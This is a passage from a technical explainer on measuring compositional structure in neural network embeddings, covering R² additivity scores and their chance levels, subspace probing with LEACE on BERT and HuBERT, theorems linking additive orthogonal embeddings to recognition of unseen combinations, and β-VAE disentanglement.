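Lower scores are better. The score is more lenient than additivity because the weights λ can differ from one picture to the next, so one red cube may contain twice as much red as another. If the red cube in the square moves from (1, 1) to (3, 1), the step from blue to red becomes 4 for cubes but stays 2 for spheres, so the embeddings are no longer additive. The score is still a perfect 0, because the centred red cube is exactly 4/3 red plus 1 cube, the centred red sphere is exactly 2/3 red plus 1 sphere, and similar weights fit the blue objects.

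The score has no fixed scale either, so Stein and colleagues report it alongside the score for random concept vectors. On the CLEVR subset, averages of labelled CLIP embeddings score 3.162 and random vectors score 4.925. On 261 bird photographs, the scores are 0.462 and 0.545. On 1,125 true and false statements embedded by the language model Llama 2, they are 3.743 and 4.348. Three methods that didn't use the labels reconstructed the embeddings of these statements slightly better than the labelled averages did, and the best scored 3.689. A lower score therefore doesn't mean the vectors are closer to the true concepts.

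In a second test from the same paper, Stein and colleagues trained a linear model to predict whether a bird was, for example, both small and white from how well its embedding matched each of the two concept vectors. The labelled averages reached a mean average precision of 0.808. The vectors from the researchers' own extraction method reached only 0.648, although their reconstruction score was slightly better (0.459 against 0.462, where lower is better). Vectors from principal component analysis reconstructed worse than both, at 0.472, but predicted slightly better than the extracted vectors, at 0.663. One plausible reason the two scores disagree is that any vector along which the pictures vary a lot helps reconstruction, whether or not it ranks white birds above brown ones.

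Uselis and colleagues fix the weights at 1 and divide by the total variance, which yields a number with a natural maximum. If ẑ_c is the sum of the mean and the concept vectors for combination c, then

R² = 1 − Σ_c ‖z_c − ẑ_c‖² / Σ_c ‖z_c − u₀‖².

R² is the share of variance that the sums account for. On a full grid, with addition and squared distance, it equals 1 minus the ratio of the tree reconstruction error to the variance. The square and the parallelogram both have an R² of 1. In the tetrahedron, each corner has squared length 3 and differs from its sum by a vector of length 1, so R² = 1 − 4/12 = 2/3. For the square with the displaced red cube, R² is 0.93, so this score does reflect the failure.

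High probe accuracy doesn't guarantee a high R². Uselis and colleagues constructed embeddings in three dimensions that linear probes classify perfectly but whose R² ranges from 0.32 to 0.83. The points can move within their regions without crossing a boundary, but such movements break additivity.

### The chance level of R²

The tetrahedron's 2/3 sounds respectable, but its embeddings have no compositional structure at all, since every pair of corners is equally far apart. Suppose an encoder gives each combination an independent random vector. Any one coordinate then consists of n^k random numbers. After subtracting their mean, these can vary in n^k − 1 dimensions, and sums of concept values cover k(n − 1) of them. Random numbers spread their variance evenly over the dimensions on average, so the expected score is

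R² = k(n − 1) / (n^k − 1).

| Grid | Expected R² of random embeddings |
|---|---|
| 2 attributes, 2 values each | 0.67 |
| 2 attributes, 3 values each | 0.50 |
| 3 attributes, 2 values each | 0.43 |
| 2 attributes, 10 values each | 0.18 |
| 6 attributes, 10 values each | 0.00005 |

(The interaction's share of 25% in the earlier calculation for two colours and two shapes was a share of the total squared length, including the mean. R² leaves the mean out, which makes the share 1/3.)

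One can also find this level by keeping the embeddings, assigning the combinations to them at random and recomputing R². Averaged over all possible assignments, the result is exactly k(n − 1)/(n^k − 1), whatever the embeddings are. On the square, a third of the assignments keep opposite corners opposite and give an R² of 1, while the others give 0.5, so the average is 2/3. A grid this small can therefore give little evidence, because even perfect additivity arises by chance one time in three. Guo and colleagues use statistical tests to guard against such chance results in their decompositions.

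A simple correction is to report (R² − chance)/(1 − chance), which is 0 for the tetrahedron and still 1 for the square. The nine combinations in the CLEVR subset need a correction like this because unstructured embeddings would have an R² of 0.5. Stein and colleagues use a random baseline that doesn't correct for chance, since it keeps the real embeddings and replaces only the concept vectors. It shows that the averages fit better than arbitrary directions, but the averages of unstructured embeddings would too.

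On the large grids, the score expected by chance is negligible. When attributes have unequal numbers of values, the numerator becomes the sum of n_i − 1 over the attributes, and the denominator is the number of combinations minus one. This gives 0.0002 for dSprites, 0.0005 for MPI3D and 0.003 for PUG-Animal. However, Uselis and colleagues found that an untrained network with random weights scores between 0.12 and 0.42 on these datasets. Its embeddings are not random, presumably because similar pictures still end up close together. The untrained network is therefore a stricter baseline than chance for measuring what training has contributed.

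### Projection, whitening and angles

Before computing R², Uselis and colleagues train a linear probe for every attribute and project the embeddings onto the span of the probes' weight vectors, because a large model also represents much that is unrelated to the dataset's attributes. They then whiten the projected embeddings.

Whitening stops one strong attribute from dominating the R² score. In one constructed example, a two-dimensional embedding expresses one attribute strongly and the other not at all. Whitening lowers R² from 0.991 to 0.564, because R² in whitened coordinates is the unweighted average, across directions, of the share of variance explained. One direction is almost fully explained, and the other is noise that the concept vectors fit slightly by chance. A perfectly additive embedding has an R² of 1 with or without whitening.

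Projection is riskier because R² then measures additivity only in the directions that the probes use. Probes trained on all four corners of the tetrahedron have weights along (1, 0, 0) for colour and (0, 1, 0) for shape. Projecting onto their span removes the third coordinate and turns the tetrahedron into the square, so R² rises from 2/3 to 1. Nearly the same happens to four random vectors in a high-dimensional space.

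This seems to matter most when there are many dimensions relative to combinations, because the probes can then fit the labels of almost any embeddings. The three large datasets have at least thirty combinations per dimension. Uselis and colleagues report that projected R² increases with the share of combinations used to train the probes, and that the largest increase comes only as the share approaches 100%.

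R² does not measure the angles between concept vectors, so Uselis and colleagues use the cross-attribute cosine. They centre the concept vectors of each attribute, scale them to length 1 and average the absolute cosine over all pairs of concepts from two attributes. The absolute value is necessary because concept vectors sum to zero within an attribute. In the parallelogram, red has a cosine of 0.8 with cube and −0.8 with sphere, so a signed average would be 0. They compute the cosines in the original space, without projection or whitening, which is essential because whitening would make the parallelogram's cosine 0.

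| Arrangement | Disentanglement | Completeness | R² | R² after projection | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Square rotated by 45 degrees | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Parallelogram | 0.42 | 0.52 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Tetrahedron | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0 |

Only plain R² separates the tetrahedron from the square, but it doesn't distinguish the other three arrangements from one another. Eastwood and Williams's scores rank the tetrahedron above the rotated square, while R² ranks it below. A low disentanglement score may mean only that the axes point in the wrong directions, which a low cosine with a high R² would show.

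The cosine also needs a baseline. Independent random vectors in 512 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.035, but the untrained network averages 0.32, so its embeddings are apparently concentrated in a few directions. Comparing cosines across attributes with those within an attribute is less informative than it looks, because if an attribute has two values, their centred vectors are exact opposites and their absolute cosine is 1 for any network.

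### Information inside and outside a subspace

An attribute may take up several dimensions, and researchers identify those dimensions in many ways. Naowarat and colleagues split the embedding space into a subspace for one attribute and the rest, then train linear probes on both parts. Retention is the accuracy in predicting the attribute from its subspace, and leakage is the accuracy in predicting it from the rest. Purity is the error rate in predicting a second attribute from the subspace, so higher is better. Interference is the error rate in predicting that second attribute from the rest, so lower is better. They compare each measure with the result for the whole embedding and the result of always guessing the most common value.

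The parallelogram shows why the choice of subspace matters. Logistic regression for colour finds the direction (0.6, −0.8), at right angles to the shape direction. All red objects lie at 0.6 along it and all blue objects at −0.6, so retention is perfect and shape can't be read from this subspace. But some colour information remains outside it, since red objects average 0.8 and blue ones −0.8 along the perpendicular direction, (0.8, 0.6).

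Using the concept vector for red, (1, 0), reverses the problem. The perpendicular coordinate now depends only on shape, so it carries no colour information, but the coordinate along (1, 0) also varies with shape, averaging 0.8 for cubes and −0.8 for spheres. No direction and its perpendicular can avoid both faults, because the colour and shape directions are not perpendicular.

LEACE, a method that Belrose and colleagues published in 2023 for erasing concepts from embeddings, avoids both faults by using an oblique projection. It whitens the space, projects orthogonally onto the whitened concept vectors and then undoes the whitening. In the parallelogram, this moves each point parallel to the shape direction until it reaches the colour line. LEACE removes this projection, which depends only on colour, and leaves a remainder that depends only on shape.

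The tetrahedron scores perfectly on all four measures with any of these methods. The colour subspace is the first coordinate. Red and blue objects have the same average in the other two coordinates, so a linear probe trained in the usual way finds no colour information in them. But the product of those two coordinates gives the colour exactly, so a nonlinear probe could recover it. Naowarat and colleagues note that their framework allows nonlinear probes, but they use only linear ones.

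Their first experiment used BERT, a language model, and a set of short biographies labelled with 28 professions and two genders. They found the subspaces on one part of the data, trained the probes on another and measured accuracy on a third. For gender, subspaces from logistic regression and LEACE both gave 99.3% accuracy, within 0.2 points of the whole embedding's accuracy. Probes using only the part of the embedding outside the regression subspace still predicted gender with 98.7% accuracy. Outside the LEACE subspace, accuracy was 58.6%, compared with 53.5% for always guessing the more common gender. BERT evidently represents gender redundantly, so a direction can predict it almost perfectly without being the only one that does.

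For profession, the methods differed more. Linear discriminant analysis, in the table below, finds the directions that best separate the classes relative to the spread within each class. The covariance method uses the span of the concept vectors.

| Profession subspace in BERT | Retention (%) | Outside information (%) | Purity (%) | Interference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 74.7 | 30.0 | 46.5 | 0.9 |
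| Logistic regression | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 76.0 | 63.0 | 26.6 | 0.8 |
| Covariance | 72.0 | 30.0 | 0.8 | 15.2 |
| LEACE | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |
| Random directions | 53.4 | 74.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Worst possible | 30.0 | 74.7 | 0.9 | 46.5 |

(Some subspaces exceed the best possible retention because probes with fewer dimensions generalise better to the test set.)

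The pattern matches the parallelogram. Logistic regression leaves a lot of information outside its subspace. The span of the concept vectors leaves none outside, but it is impure because gender is 99.2% decodable from it. LEACE matches discriminant analysis on retention and purity, and the covariance method on outside information and interference, to within 0.3 points for all four attributes that Naowarat and colleagues studied. This follows from the geometry, since LEACE reads the attribute along the directions of discriminant analysis but removes the span of the concept vectors.

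None of the methods gives good purity for profession, and removing the profession subspace with LEACE raises the error for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. Men and women are not equally common in every profession, so part of this overlap may come from the data rather than from BERT. Naowarat and colleagues acknowledge that no method can separate attributes that are fundamentally entangled. In synthetic data containing every combination of attributes, such an overlap could only come from the encoder.

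Random subspaces are an important baseline. A random subspace identifies the profession 53.4% of the time, compared with 30% for guessing, and the gender more than 95% of the time. After the researchers fine-tuned BERT to classify professions, a random subspace did as well as the whole embedding, at 84.1%. In that case, retention alone can't be used to tell whether a method found the right subspace.

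The second experiment used HuBERT, a speech model, with 39 phones (speech sounds) and 40 speakers. With LEACE, phone accuracy was 82.6% inside the phone subspace and 29.6% outside it, compared with 87.8% for the whole embedding. Speakers were much harder to isolate. Speaker accuracy was 48.9% inside the supposed speaker subspace and 54.4% outside it, so the subspace held less information about speakers than the rest of the embedding did. Measuring only interference would not have revealed this problem, because the phone and speaker subspaces barely interfered with each other.

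Naowarat and colleagues found the subspace using different speakers from those used to train and test the probes. When they instead found it from the probes' own training data, all four measures were close to their best values. LEACE guarantees that no linear information remains outside the subspace, but only on the data used to find it. Different speakers are a harder test than held-out combinations because the concepts themselves are new.

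More speakers helped a little. With 1,172 speakers and the subspace still limited to 40 dimensions, retention was 60.9% and outside information 39.7%. Allowing 500 of the 768 dimensions brought these to 77.4% and 6.9%, close to the ideal. But the error in predicting phones from inside the speaker subspace fell from 89.0% to 30.2%, so the subspace now also contained much of the phone information. At 700 dimensions, this error was 13.9%, barely above the 12.2% for the whole embedding, and the error in predicting phones from outside the subspace had risen to 36.6%.

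## What recognising unseen combinations requires of the embeddings

A low R² or a high cross-attribute cosine matters in practice only if it stops a model from recognising concepts in new combinations. Uselis and colleagues prove that it must do so under certain conditions. If linear classifiers trained on only some of the combinations recognise every concept in all of them, and make the same predictions whichever combinations they were trained on, then the embeddings must be exactly additive, with orthogonal attributes. This result depends heavily on the requirement that the predictions be identical, as a small calculation shows.

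### Learning colour from three combinations

In the earlier example, a colour probe was trained on three combinations, leaving out the blue sphere, and misclassified the blue sphere only on the tetrahedron. Leaving out each of the other combinations in turn reveals more errors. The boundary with the widest margin crosses the shortest line between the red and blue training objects halfway along, at right angles. If a colour has two training objects, this line can end anywhere on the segment between them. Scores are easiest to compare if the ends of the line score +1 (red) and −1 (blue).

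Suppose the red sphere is missing from the parallelogram. The only red object is then the red cube at (1.8, 0.6), and the nearest blue point is the blue cube at (−0.2, 0.6). The line between them is horizontal and its midpoint is (0.8, 0.6), so the score of an embedding z is z₁ − 0.8. The red sphere has z₁ = 0.2, so it scores −0.6 and is wrongly classified as blue. If the blue sphere is missing instead, the shortest line from the blue cube to the segment joining the two red objects ends at (0.52, −0.36). The score is then z₁ − 1.33z₂, and the blue sphere scores −1, so it is correctly classified as blue.

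| Missing from training | Its score in the square | In the parallelogram | In the tetrahedron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | 1 | 1 | −0.33 (wrong) |
| Red sphere | 1 | −0.6 (wrong) | −0.33 (wrong) |
| Blue cube | −1 | 0.6 (wrong) | 0.33 (wrong) |
| Blue sphere | −1 | −1 | 0.33 (wrong) |

On the square, the classifier is z₁ every time. On the tetrahedron, the missing object is equally far from the other three and ends up with whichever colour has two training examples. (This assumes that the classifier has an offset, as probes normally do. Without one it would get all four right, but only because this tetrahedron is centred on the origin, so that each corner is minus the sum of the others.)

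A parallelogram can be somewhat slanted without causing errors. If all its sides have the same length and c is the cosine between red and cube, the missing red sphere gets a score of 1 − 2c. The classifier is therefore wrong only if c is above 0.5, an angle of less than 60 degrees. If a change of shape moves an embedding r times as far as a change of colour, the score is 1 − 2rc. With r = 5, a cosine just above 0.1 is enough to cause an error, so faintly expressed attributes need to be much closer to orthogonal.

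A parallelogram with equal sides and an angle of 70 degrees passes all of these tests, for both shape and colour. Moving a corner of the square slightly also causes no errors. Recognising held-out combinations correctly therefore requires neither exact orthogonality nor exact additivity, at least in this small example.

### Three requirements and a proof

Uselis and colleagues set three requirements:

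- Divisibility: for every combination, some region of the embedding space gets exactly that combination of labels from the classifiers.
- Transferability: after training on any permitted set of combinations, the classifiers label all combinations correctly.
- Stability: classifiers trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities for every input.

Transferability implies divisibility, which is listed separately because it leads to a bound on the number of dimensions. The 70-degree parallelogram is transferable and divisible but not stable, because its colour score depends on which combination is left out of training. The score is z₁ − 0.34 when the red sphere is left out and z₁ − 0.36z₂ when the blue sphere is left out.

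The theorem covers k attributes with two values each and assumes one fixed embedding for each of the 2^k combinations. Each attribute has a linear classifier trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy. The permitted training sets are either all sets of 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations (one more than half) or all crosses, which here contain k + 1 combinations. With two attributes, both rules permit any three of the four combinations.

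The proof is short in the two-by-two world. When the blue sphere is missing from the training set, the blue cube is the only blue training object, so it must be exactly on the margin, with a colour score of −1. Each of the other combinations is likewise the only one of its colour in some training set. By stability, the classifier is the same for all these training sets, so every red object has a colour score of exactly 1 and every blue object exactly −1. By the same argument, every cube has a shape score of 1 and every sphere −1.

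When the blue sphere is missing, the shortest line from blue to red starts at the blue cube, which has a shape score of 1. It ends somewhere between the red cube and the red sphere, where shape scores range from 1 to −1, so the step from blue to red can't raise the shape score. When the red sphere is missing, the shortest line starts somewhere between the blue cube and the blue sphere and ends at the red cube, so the step can't lower the shape score.

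But by stability, the colour classifier has the same weights w in both cases, and these fix the step as 2w/‖w‖², so the two steps are the same vector. The step must therefore leave the shape score unchanged, which is possible only if it runs from the blue cube to the red cube. The other two training sets show that the same vector leads from the blue sphere to the red sphere. Red cube minus blue cube thus equals red sphere minus blue sphere, which is additivity. A change of colour moves the embedding along the colour weights, a change of shape moves it along the shape weights, and neither affects the other's score, so the two directions are orthogonal.

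The argument uses classifiers scaled to a margin of 1. This is a simplification, because gradient descent on separable data keeps increasing the norm of the weights, and only their direction converges. A more important limitation is that the theorem covers only exact stability, which Uselis and colleagues call an idealisation. They leave approximate stability to future work, so there is no result yet on how far from additive the embeddings can be if retraining changes the predictions slightly.

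Trager and colleagues, in their work on interaction terms, derive a weaker kind of orthogonality, starting instead from a trained softmax model. They ask when each attribute of the input affects only the matching attribute of the output, up to a factor that depends on the input alone. One condition is that the input's colour vectors be orthogonal to the output's shape vectors, and the input's shape vectors to the output's colour vectors. The original parallelogram can meet this condition. Its best colour classifier, trained on all four corners, has weights (1, −1.33), which are orthogonal to the cube vector (0.8, 0.6), and its best shape classifier has weights (0, 1.67), which are orthogonal to the red vector (1, 0).

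A trained classifier can separate colour from shape perfectly even when the colour and shape embeddings are not orthogonal. Orthogonality of the embeddings matters when a distance-based method must learn the classifier from a few combinations.

### From the structure back to recognition

Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse. If two-valued attributes have additive, orthogonal embeddings, training on any permitted set gives the same classifiers, which are always right. The vector from any mixture of blue objects to any mixture of red ones is the change from blue to red plus some multiples of the changes in other attributes. Those other changes are at right angles to the colour change, so by Pythagoras's theorem they can only make the vector longer. The shortest line therefore has the direction and length of the colour change.

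This works for any training set that contains, for each attribute, two combinations that differ only in that attribute. A cross contains such pairs by design. Any set with one more than half of the combinations also contains them, because the 2^k combinations form 2^(k−1) pairs that differ only in a given attribute, such as colour, and a set with more combinations than there are pairs must include both members of at least one pair.

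The results are weaker for attributes with more than two values. If the embeddings are additive, one can recover all the concept vectors from a cross by solving linear equations, rebuild the embeddings of the missing combinations and fit classifiers to them. But ordinary training on the cross may not find these classifiers. The necessity theorem is also proved only for attributes with two values, so tests for additivity and orthogonality on datasets with ten colours rely on what Uselis and colleagues call a natural extension.

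The theorem is also restricted to a fixed encoder. It establishes where the embedding of a pink cat on the moon must be for classifiers trained on other pictures to recognise it, but not how an encoder that has never processed such a picture would come to put it there.

### How many dimensions are needed

If linear classifiers are to recognise every concept in all n^k combinations, the embeddings need at least k dimensions, one per attribute. To prove this, Uselis and colleagues keep only two values of each attribute, so that each attribute has a single boundary. The k boundaries must divide the space into at least 2^k regions. In d dimensions, k flat boundaries create at most

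C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + … + C(k, d)

regions, where C(k, r) is the number of ways to choose r of the k boundaries. This is less than 2^k whenever d is less than k. Three lines, for example, divide a plane into at most seven regions, but three two-valued attributes have eight combinations.

The number of dimensions needed doesn't depend on how many values each attribute has, because all of an attribute's values can lie along one line. If each attribute has its own coordinate z and its values are numbered from 1 to n, value j can be given the score 2jz − j². This equals z² − (z − j)², so the value nearest to z scores highest. Six attributes with ten values each then need only six dimensions for their million combinations, although the values along each line are tightly packed.

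A single threshold for deciding whether a picture matches the caption "red" would be easiest to set if every match had the same score α and every mismatch the same lower score β. Uselis and colleagues show that such uniform scores require many more dimensions, at least 1 + k(n − 1) (except when α = −(n − 1)β), or 55 for the six attributes. Replacing each embedding with the sum of its concept vectors then leaves all the scores unchanged, so the classifiers can't distinguish the embeddings from purely additive ones.

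The lower bound limits a 512-dimensional embedding to 512 attributes if every combination has to be readable. A network can store more features than it has dimensions when only a few are present at a time, but then some combinations are no longer readable.

### What ordinary classification losses produce

The theorems describe embeddings that already support recognition of new combinations, but networks trained from scratch will not necessarily learn such embeddings. Uselis and colleagues found that additive and orthogonal structure did emerge in synthetic experiments with standard classification losses, especially as the number of attributes grew.

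The reason is fairly clear if training also penalises the squared lengths of the classifiers' weights and of the embeddings, the way weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights) does. Suppose the classifiers must give every red object and every cube a score of at least 1, and every blue object and every sphere at most −1. In the square, the embeddings have a total squared length of 8 and the two weight vectors a total of 2, so the product is 16. The tetrahedron's weights also total 2, but its embeddings total 12 because of the third coordinate, which neither classifier uses, so the product is 24. The parallelogram's embeddings total 8, but its classifiers need longer weights to cancel the slant, which brings the product to 44. No arrangement has a product below 16, so the penalty favours the square.

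This depends on having separate labels for colour and shape. If the labels treat the four combinations as four unrelated classes, the same kind of penalty favours the tetrahedron, whose corners are equally far apart. The argument also assumes that training includes every combination and can move each embedding freely. A real encoder computes all its embeddings with the same weights, and the loss doesn't directly constrain combinations that are absent from training.

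The choice of loss also affects the number of dimensions. Uselis and colleagues found that models trained with softmax cross-entropy came closest to the minimum of k, while binary cross-entropy typically needed about 2k. Restricting the embeddings to a sphere added roughly one more dimension. Binary cross-entropy probably needs twice as many because it treats each value as a separate yes-or-no classification. If small, medium and large objects lie along a line, no linear score is positive for the medium ones and negative for both of the others. Softmax only requires "medium" to score higher than "small" and "large" for the medium objects, which is possible on a line. With two dimensions per attribute, the values can lie on a curve such as a circle, where a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest.

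### Pretrained vision models

Uselis and colleagues then measured more than two dozen pretrained models with 22 million to 3.6 billion parameters. The models included several families of CLIP models, SigLIP (which also learns from pictures and captions, but with a yes-or-no loss for each pair) and three generations of DINO, which learns from pictures alone. On dSprites, MPI3D and PUG-Animal, R² after projection and whitening was 0.4 to 0.6. On each dataset, every trained model scored higher than the untrained network (0.12 to 0.42). Because the DINO models show the same pattern, captions can't be the only source of the additive structure.

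Cosines across attributes averaged 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 for the untrained network, a clearer difference than the one in R². On ImageNet-AO, whose pictures have adjective-noun labels, the average cosine between adjectives and nouns was 0.07 for one large CLIP model and 0.49 for the untrained network. Another CLIP model of the same size, trained on different data, had almost the same cosines.

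The part of the embeddings that the sums don't explain is harder to interpret. Uselis and colleagues found that it was spread over many principal directions and concluded that it isn't structured. But interaction terms can also take up many dimensions, and with one picture per combination, the unexplained part consists entirely of interaction terms.

The concept vectors of ordered attributes occupied few dimensions. In one CLIP model, a single dimension held 95% of the variance among the six sizes in dSprites, and four dimensions were enough for the ten vertical positions in MPI3D. Unordered attributes, such as the kind of animal, needed more dimensions. This agrees with the prediction that concept vectors must become nearly collinear when many attributes share a small space. But six attributes can fit in 768 dimensions without becoming collinear, and the pattern may instead arise because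 similar sizes produce similar embeddings.

### Correlation and cause

Models with a higher R² were also better at recognising concepts in held-out combinations. The correlation appeared on all three datasets and at every share of training combinations from 0.1% to 99.9%. It also appeared when Uselis and colleagues used caption embeddings as classifiers instead of trained probes. They mention an earlier study by Abbasi and colleagues in which CLIP models that scored higher on disentanglement were also more accurate on ImageNet-AO.

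Additive structure and higher accuracy could both result from how strongly an encoder represents the attributes, so these results don't show that the structure causes the accuracy. If an encoder barely represents orientation, a probe for orientation will do badly on both training and held-out combinations. R² will also fall, because whitening gives the probe's noisy direction as much weight as any other. Better encoders would then have higher accuracy and higher R² even if geometry made no difference to recognition.

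One could separate these explanations by comparing encoders with equal accuracy on the training combinations, or by changing the geometry of one encoder and measuring the effect. The comparison between pretrained models does neither. The theorem supplies a mechanism, which makes a causal effect more plausible, but it concerns exact structure and perfect recognition, and the trained models are far from exact structure.

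Some of the results suggest that models can do well without a high R². When the probes were trained on many combinations, accuracy on dSprites and MPI3D approached its ceiling, and differences in R² mattered little. The correlation between R² and accuracy would be more convincing if it held on a harder test than randomly chosen training combinations, such as one that leaves all red hearts out of training.

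### Tasks other than naming the concepts

A linear classifier on additive embeddings can identify the colour and the shape, but many tasks need an answer that depends on both. In *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) study which of these tasks a readout can extend to new combinations. They assume that the dot product of two embeddings depends only on how many concepts they share. The square satisfies this, with dot products of 2, 0 and −2 for two, one and no shared concepts. So does the tetrahedron, with 3, −1 and −1. The parallelogram doesn't, because the dot product of an embedding with itself is 3.6 for the red cube and 0.4 for the red sphere.

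They consider linear readouts that gradient descent trains from zero weights. Such a readout depends on the embeddings only through their dot products, so it is a kernel model. They prove that its output for any combination is a sum of one value for each concept and one for each group of concepts that occurred together in training. If there are only two attributes, such as colour and shape, a new pair has no value of its own, so the output is the colour's value plus the shape's value. This holds even if the embeddings contain interaction terms, which can let the readout fit arbitrary training data.

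This rules out some simple inferences, such as deducing A = C from A = B and B = C. Suppose that A, B and C are equivalent, as are D, E and F, and that A–C, D–F, A–F and D–C are all new pairs. The outputs for the first two pairs must add up to the same total as the outputs for the last two, since the same four values appear in both. But the first two pairs are equivalent and the last two aren't, so the model can't classify all four correctly. A model can still learn that A > B and B > C and conclude that A > C, because it can give each item a value and subtract.

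Interaction terms distort predictions even when the right answer is a sum. In a task described by Lippl and Stachenfeld, each of two concepts has a hidden number from −4 to 4, and the target is their sum. The training set contains only pairs in which at least one number is 0. For the pair (3, 0), the readout can produce the 3 from a value for the first concept, a value for the pair, or a mixture of both. Gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, which is a mixture. The value for a training pair doesn't contribute to the prediction for a new pair, so that prediction is too close to zero. They call this a memorisation leak.

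Its size depends on how strongly the embeddings represent single concepts. For two attributes, the measure they use comes to

S = (K₁ − K₀) / (K₂ − K₀),

where K₀, K₁ and K₂ are the dot products for no, one and two shared concepts. S is 0.5 for the square and 0 for the tetrahedron, where sharing one concept brings two objects no closer than sharing none. If the training set contains all pairs that include at least one of p chosen numbers (with an average of zero), the readout multiplies the correct sum for a new pair by

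m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S).

With S = 0.4 and p = 1, m is 2/3, so the prediction for 3 + 4 is about 4.7 instead of 7. Training on three such numbers instead of one raises m to 0.86. A leak of this kind doesn't necessarily change which class scores higher. But m depends on the training set, so the predictions do too, and stability fails unless S is 0.5.

Correlations in the training data can do more damage. In another task, a context attribute determines which of two features gives the answer. Each feature belongs to category 1 or category 2, and the hardest version leaves out of training every example whose first feature is in category 2 and second feature is in category 1. The rule "answer 1 in the first context and 2 in the second" is then right on two thirds of the training examples but wrong on all the missing ones. Kernel models got either all or none of the missing examples right, depending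 on how strongly the embeddings represented pairs of concepts relative to single ones. When the training set left out fewer examples, this rule was less accurate on the training data, and far more models learned the correct one.

Lippl and Stachenfeld tested these predictions on ordinary deep networks trained on images made by joining two or three handwritten digits or small photographs. The networks' predictions for new sums were again too small by a roughly constant factor, and larger training sets reduced the error. On the context task, accuracy was above chance in the easier versions and below chance in the hardest. Agreement with the theory was imperfect. For example, some networks didn't fully fit the training data, and the theory doesn't predict how large the effects should be.

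The proof that additive, orthogonal embeddings are sufficient is about naming the concepts themselves, so these results don't contradict it. Interaction terms only do harm in the addition task, but a linear readout can't solve the context task from purely additive embeddings, as with the macaques' rewarded pairings. A loss that removes interaction terms completely would therefore make some tasks unlearnable for a linear readout.

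### The influence of initialisation and architecture

Some of the geometry is present before training. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that if the dot product of two inputs depends only on how many concepts they share, then so does the dot product of the corresponding outputs of a network with random weights, in the limit of infinite width. An input with one coordinate per concept, set to 1 if the concept is present, meets this condition. So the additive structure that Trager and colleagues found in an untrained transformer, whose inputs had one token per concept, is not very surprising. Pixels don't meet the condition, because two pictures of red things can differ in almost every pixel.

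Random layers also weaken the additive part. In a very wide ReLU network without biases, S falls from 0.5 at the input to about 0.43 after one layer, 0.38 after two and 0.34 after three. A linear readout of the third layer, trained on the addition task with p = 1, would predict only about half the correct value for each new sum. In the limit of infinite depth, the embeddings represent only whole combinations, and the readout becomes a look-up table of the training examples.

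How much of this remains after training depends partly on the initial weights. When the initial weights are large or the network is very wide, training barely changes the internal embeddings, and the kernel theory describes the network well. Small initial weights or narrow layers allow larger changes. The deep networks in the experiments were not in the idealised regime but showed the same kinds of errors, which suggests that the theory holds somewhat beyond its assumptions.

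The type of layer also has an effect. Convolutional networks combine nearby pixels first, so Lippl and Stachenfeld expected them to mix two digits more when the digits were closer together. At smaller distances, S was indeed lower in an intermediate layer, and the network underestimated new sums by more. Moving the digits apart reduced the problem without changing the loss function. It also helped in residual networks, but only slightly in vision transformers.

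Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, studied small networks that each draw a single image, such as a skull, by computing a colour for every position. They changed one weight at a time and used a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed its subject. They measured compositionality as the share of weights for which the subject remained recognisable after the change. This share peaked at a particular depth, which differed between images, and dropped when they added or removed layers.

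It also mattered which connections remained. When Do and colleagues removed neurons that nearly duplicated others and then retrained the rest, one network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343 and its internal patterns became more regular. On a measure of how well a picture withstands small changes to the weights, networks pruned to the same size by three standard methods scored 0, while theirs scored at least 0.05. A network could do well on this measure without having a vector for any concept, so the result is at best indirect evidence about additive embeddings.

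## Objectives that separate factors with few or no labels

A classifier's loss favours the square over the tetrahedron only if colour and shape have separate labels. Most pictures have no labels, so in the late 2010s many researchers tried to get one coordinate per attribute from pictures alone. They trained autoencoders, in which a decoder network rebuilds the picture from the encoder's embedding, and hoped that the most compact embedding would consist of the attributes.

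### The variational autoencoder and β-VAE

In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder outputs a mean μ_i and a variance σ_i² for each coordinate. Training draws an embedding z at random from these normal distributions and passes it to the decoder, which assigns a probability to every possible picture. The loss for a picture x is

L = −E[log p(x | z)] + KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is the reconstruction error, which is low when the decoder gives the original picture a high probability. In the second term, q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution for this picture and p(z), the prior, is a standard normal distribution with independent coordinates. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. Here it equals

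½ Σ_i (μ_i² + σ_i² − 1 − ln σ_i²).

A coordinate that ignores the picture has mean 0 and variance 1, which adds nothing to the KL term. One with mean 1 and variance 0.1 adds 1.2. The KL term thus penalizes encoding information, and using a coordinate lowers the loss only if reconstruction improves by more than the penalty.

β-VAE, which Higgins and colleagues proposed in 2017, multiplies the KL term by a number β, usually above 1. With β = 4, the same coordinate costs 4.8. According to *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018), the idea was that a stronger pull towards the prior would limit the embedding's capacity and push its coordinates towards independence.

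A simple case shows how this can line up coordinates with attributes. Suppose the decoder is linear with pixel noise of variance 1, and treat a picture as a point in the space of all pixel values. A unit change in position moves this point by 3, and a unit change in size moves it by 1 at right angles. With the best choice of variances, the only part of the loss that depends on the orientation of the coordinates is

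½β Σ_i ln(1 + s_i²/β),

where s_i is the distance that a unit change in coordinate i moves the picture. With one coordinate for position and one for size, the s_i² are 9 and 1, and the expression is 1.50 for β = 1. Rotating the embedding by 45 degrees makes both of them 5, which raises it to 1.79. With β = 4 and the same decoder, the gap grows from 0.29 to 0.44.

The reason is that the encoder adds noise to each coordinate separately. If position and size each have their own coordinate, the encoder can record position precisely and size roughly, whereas the rotated embedding needs both coordinates to be fairly precise. But if both attributes change the picture by the same amount, every rotation has the same loss. This may well be the case for horizontal and vertical position.

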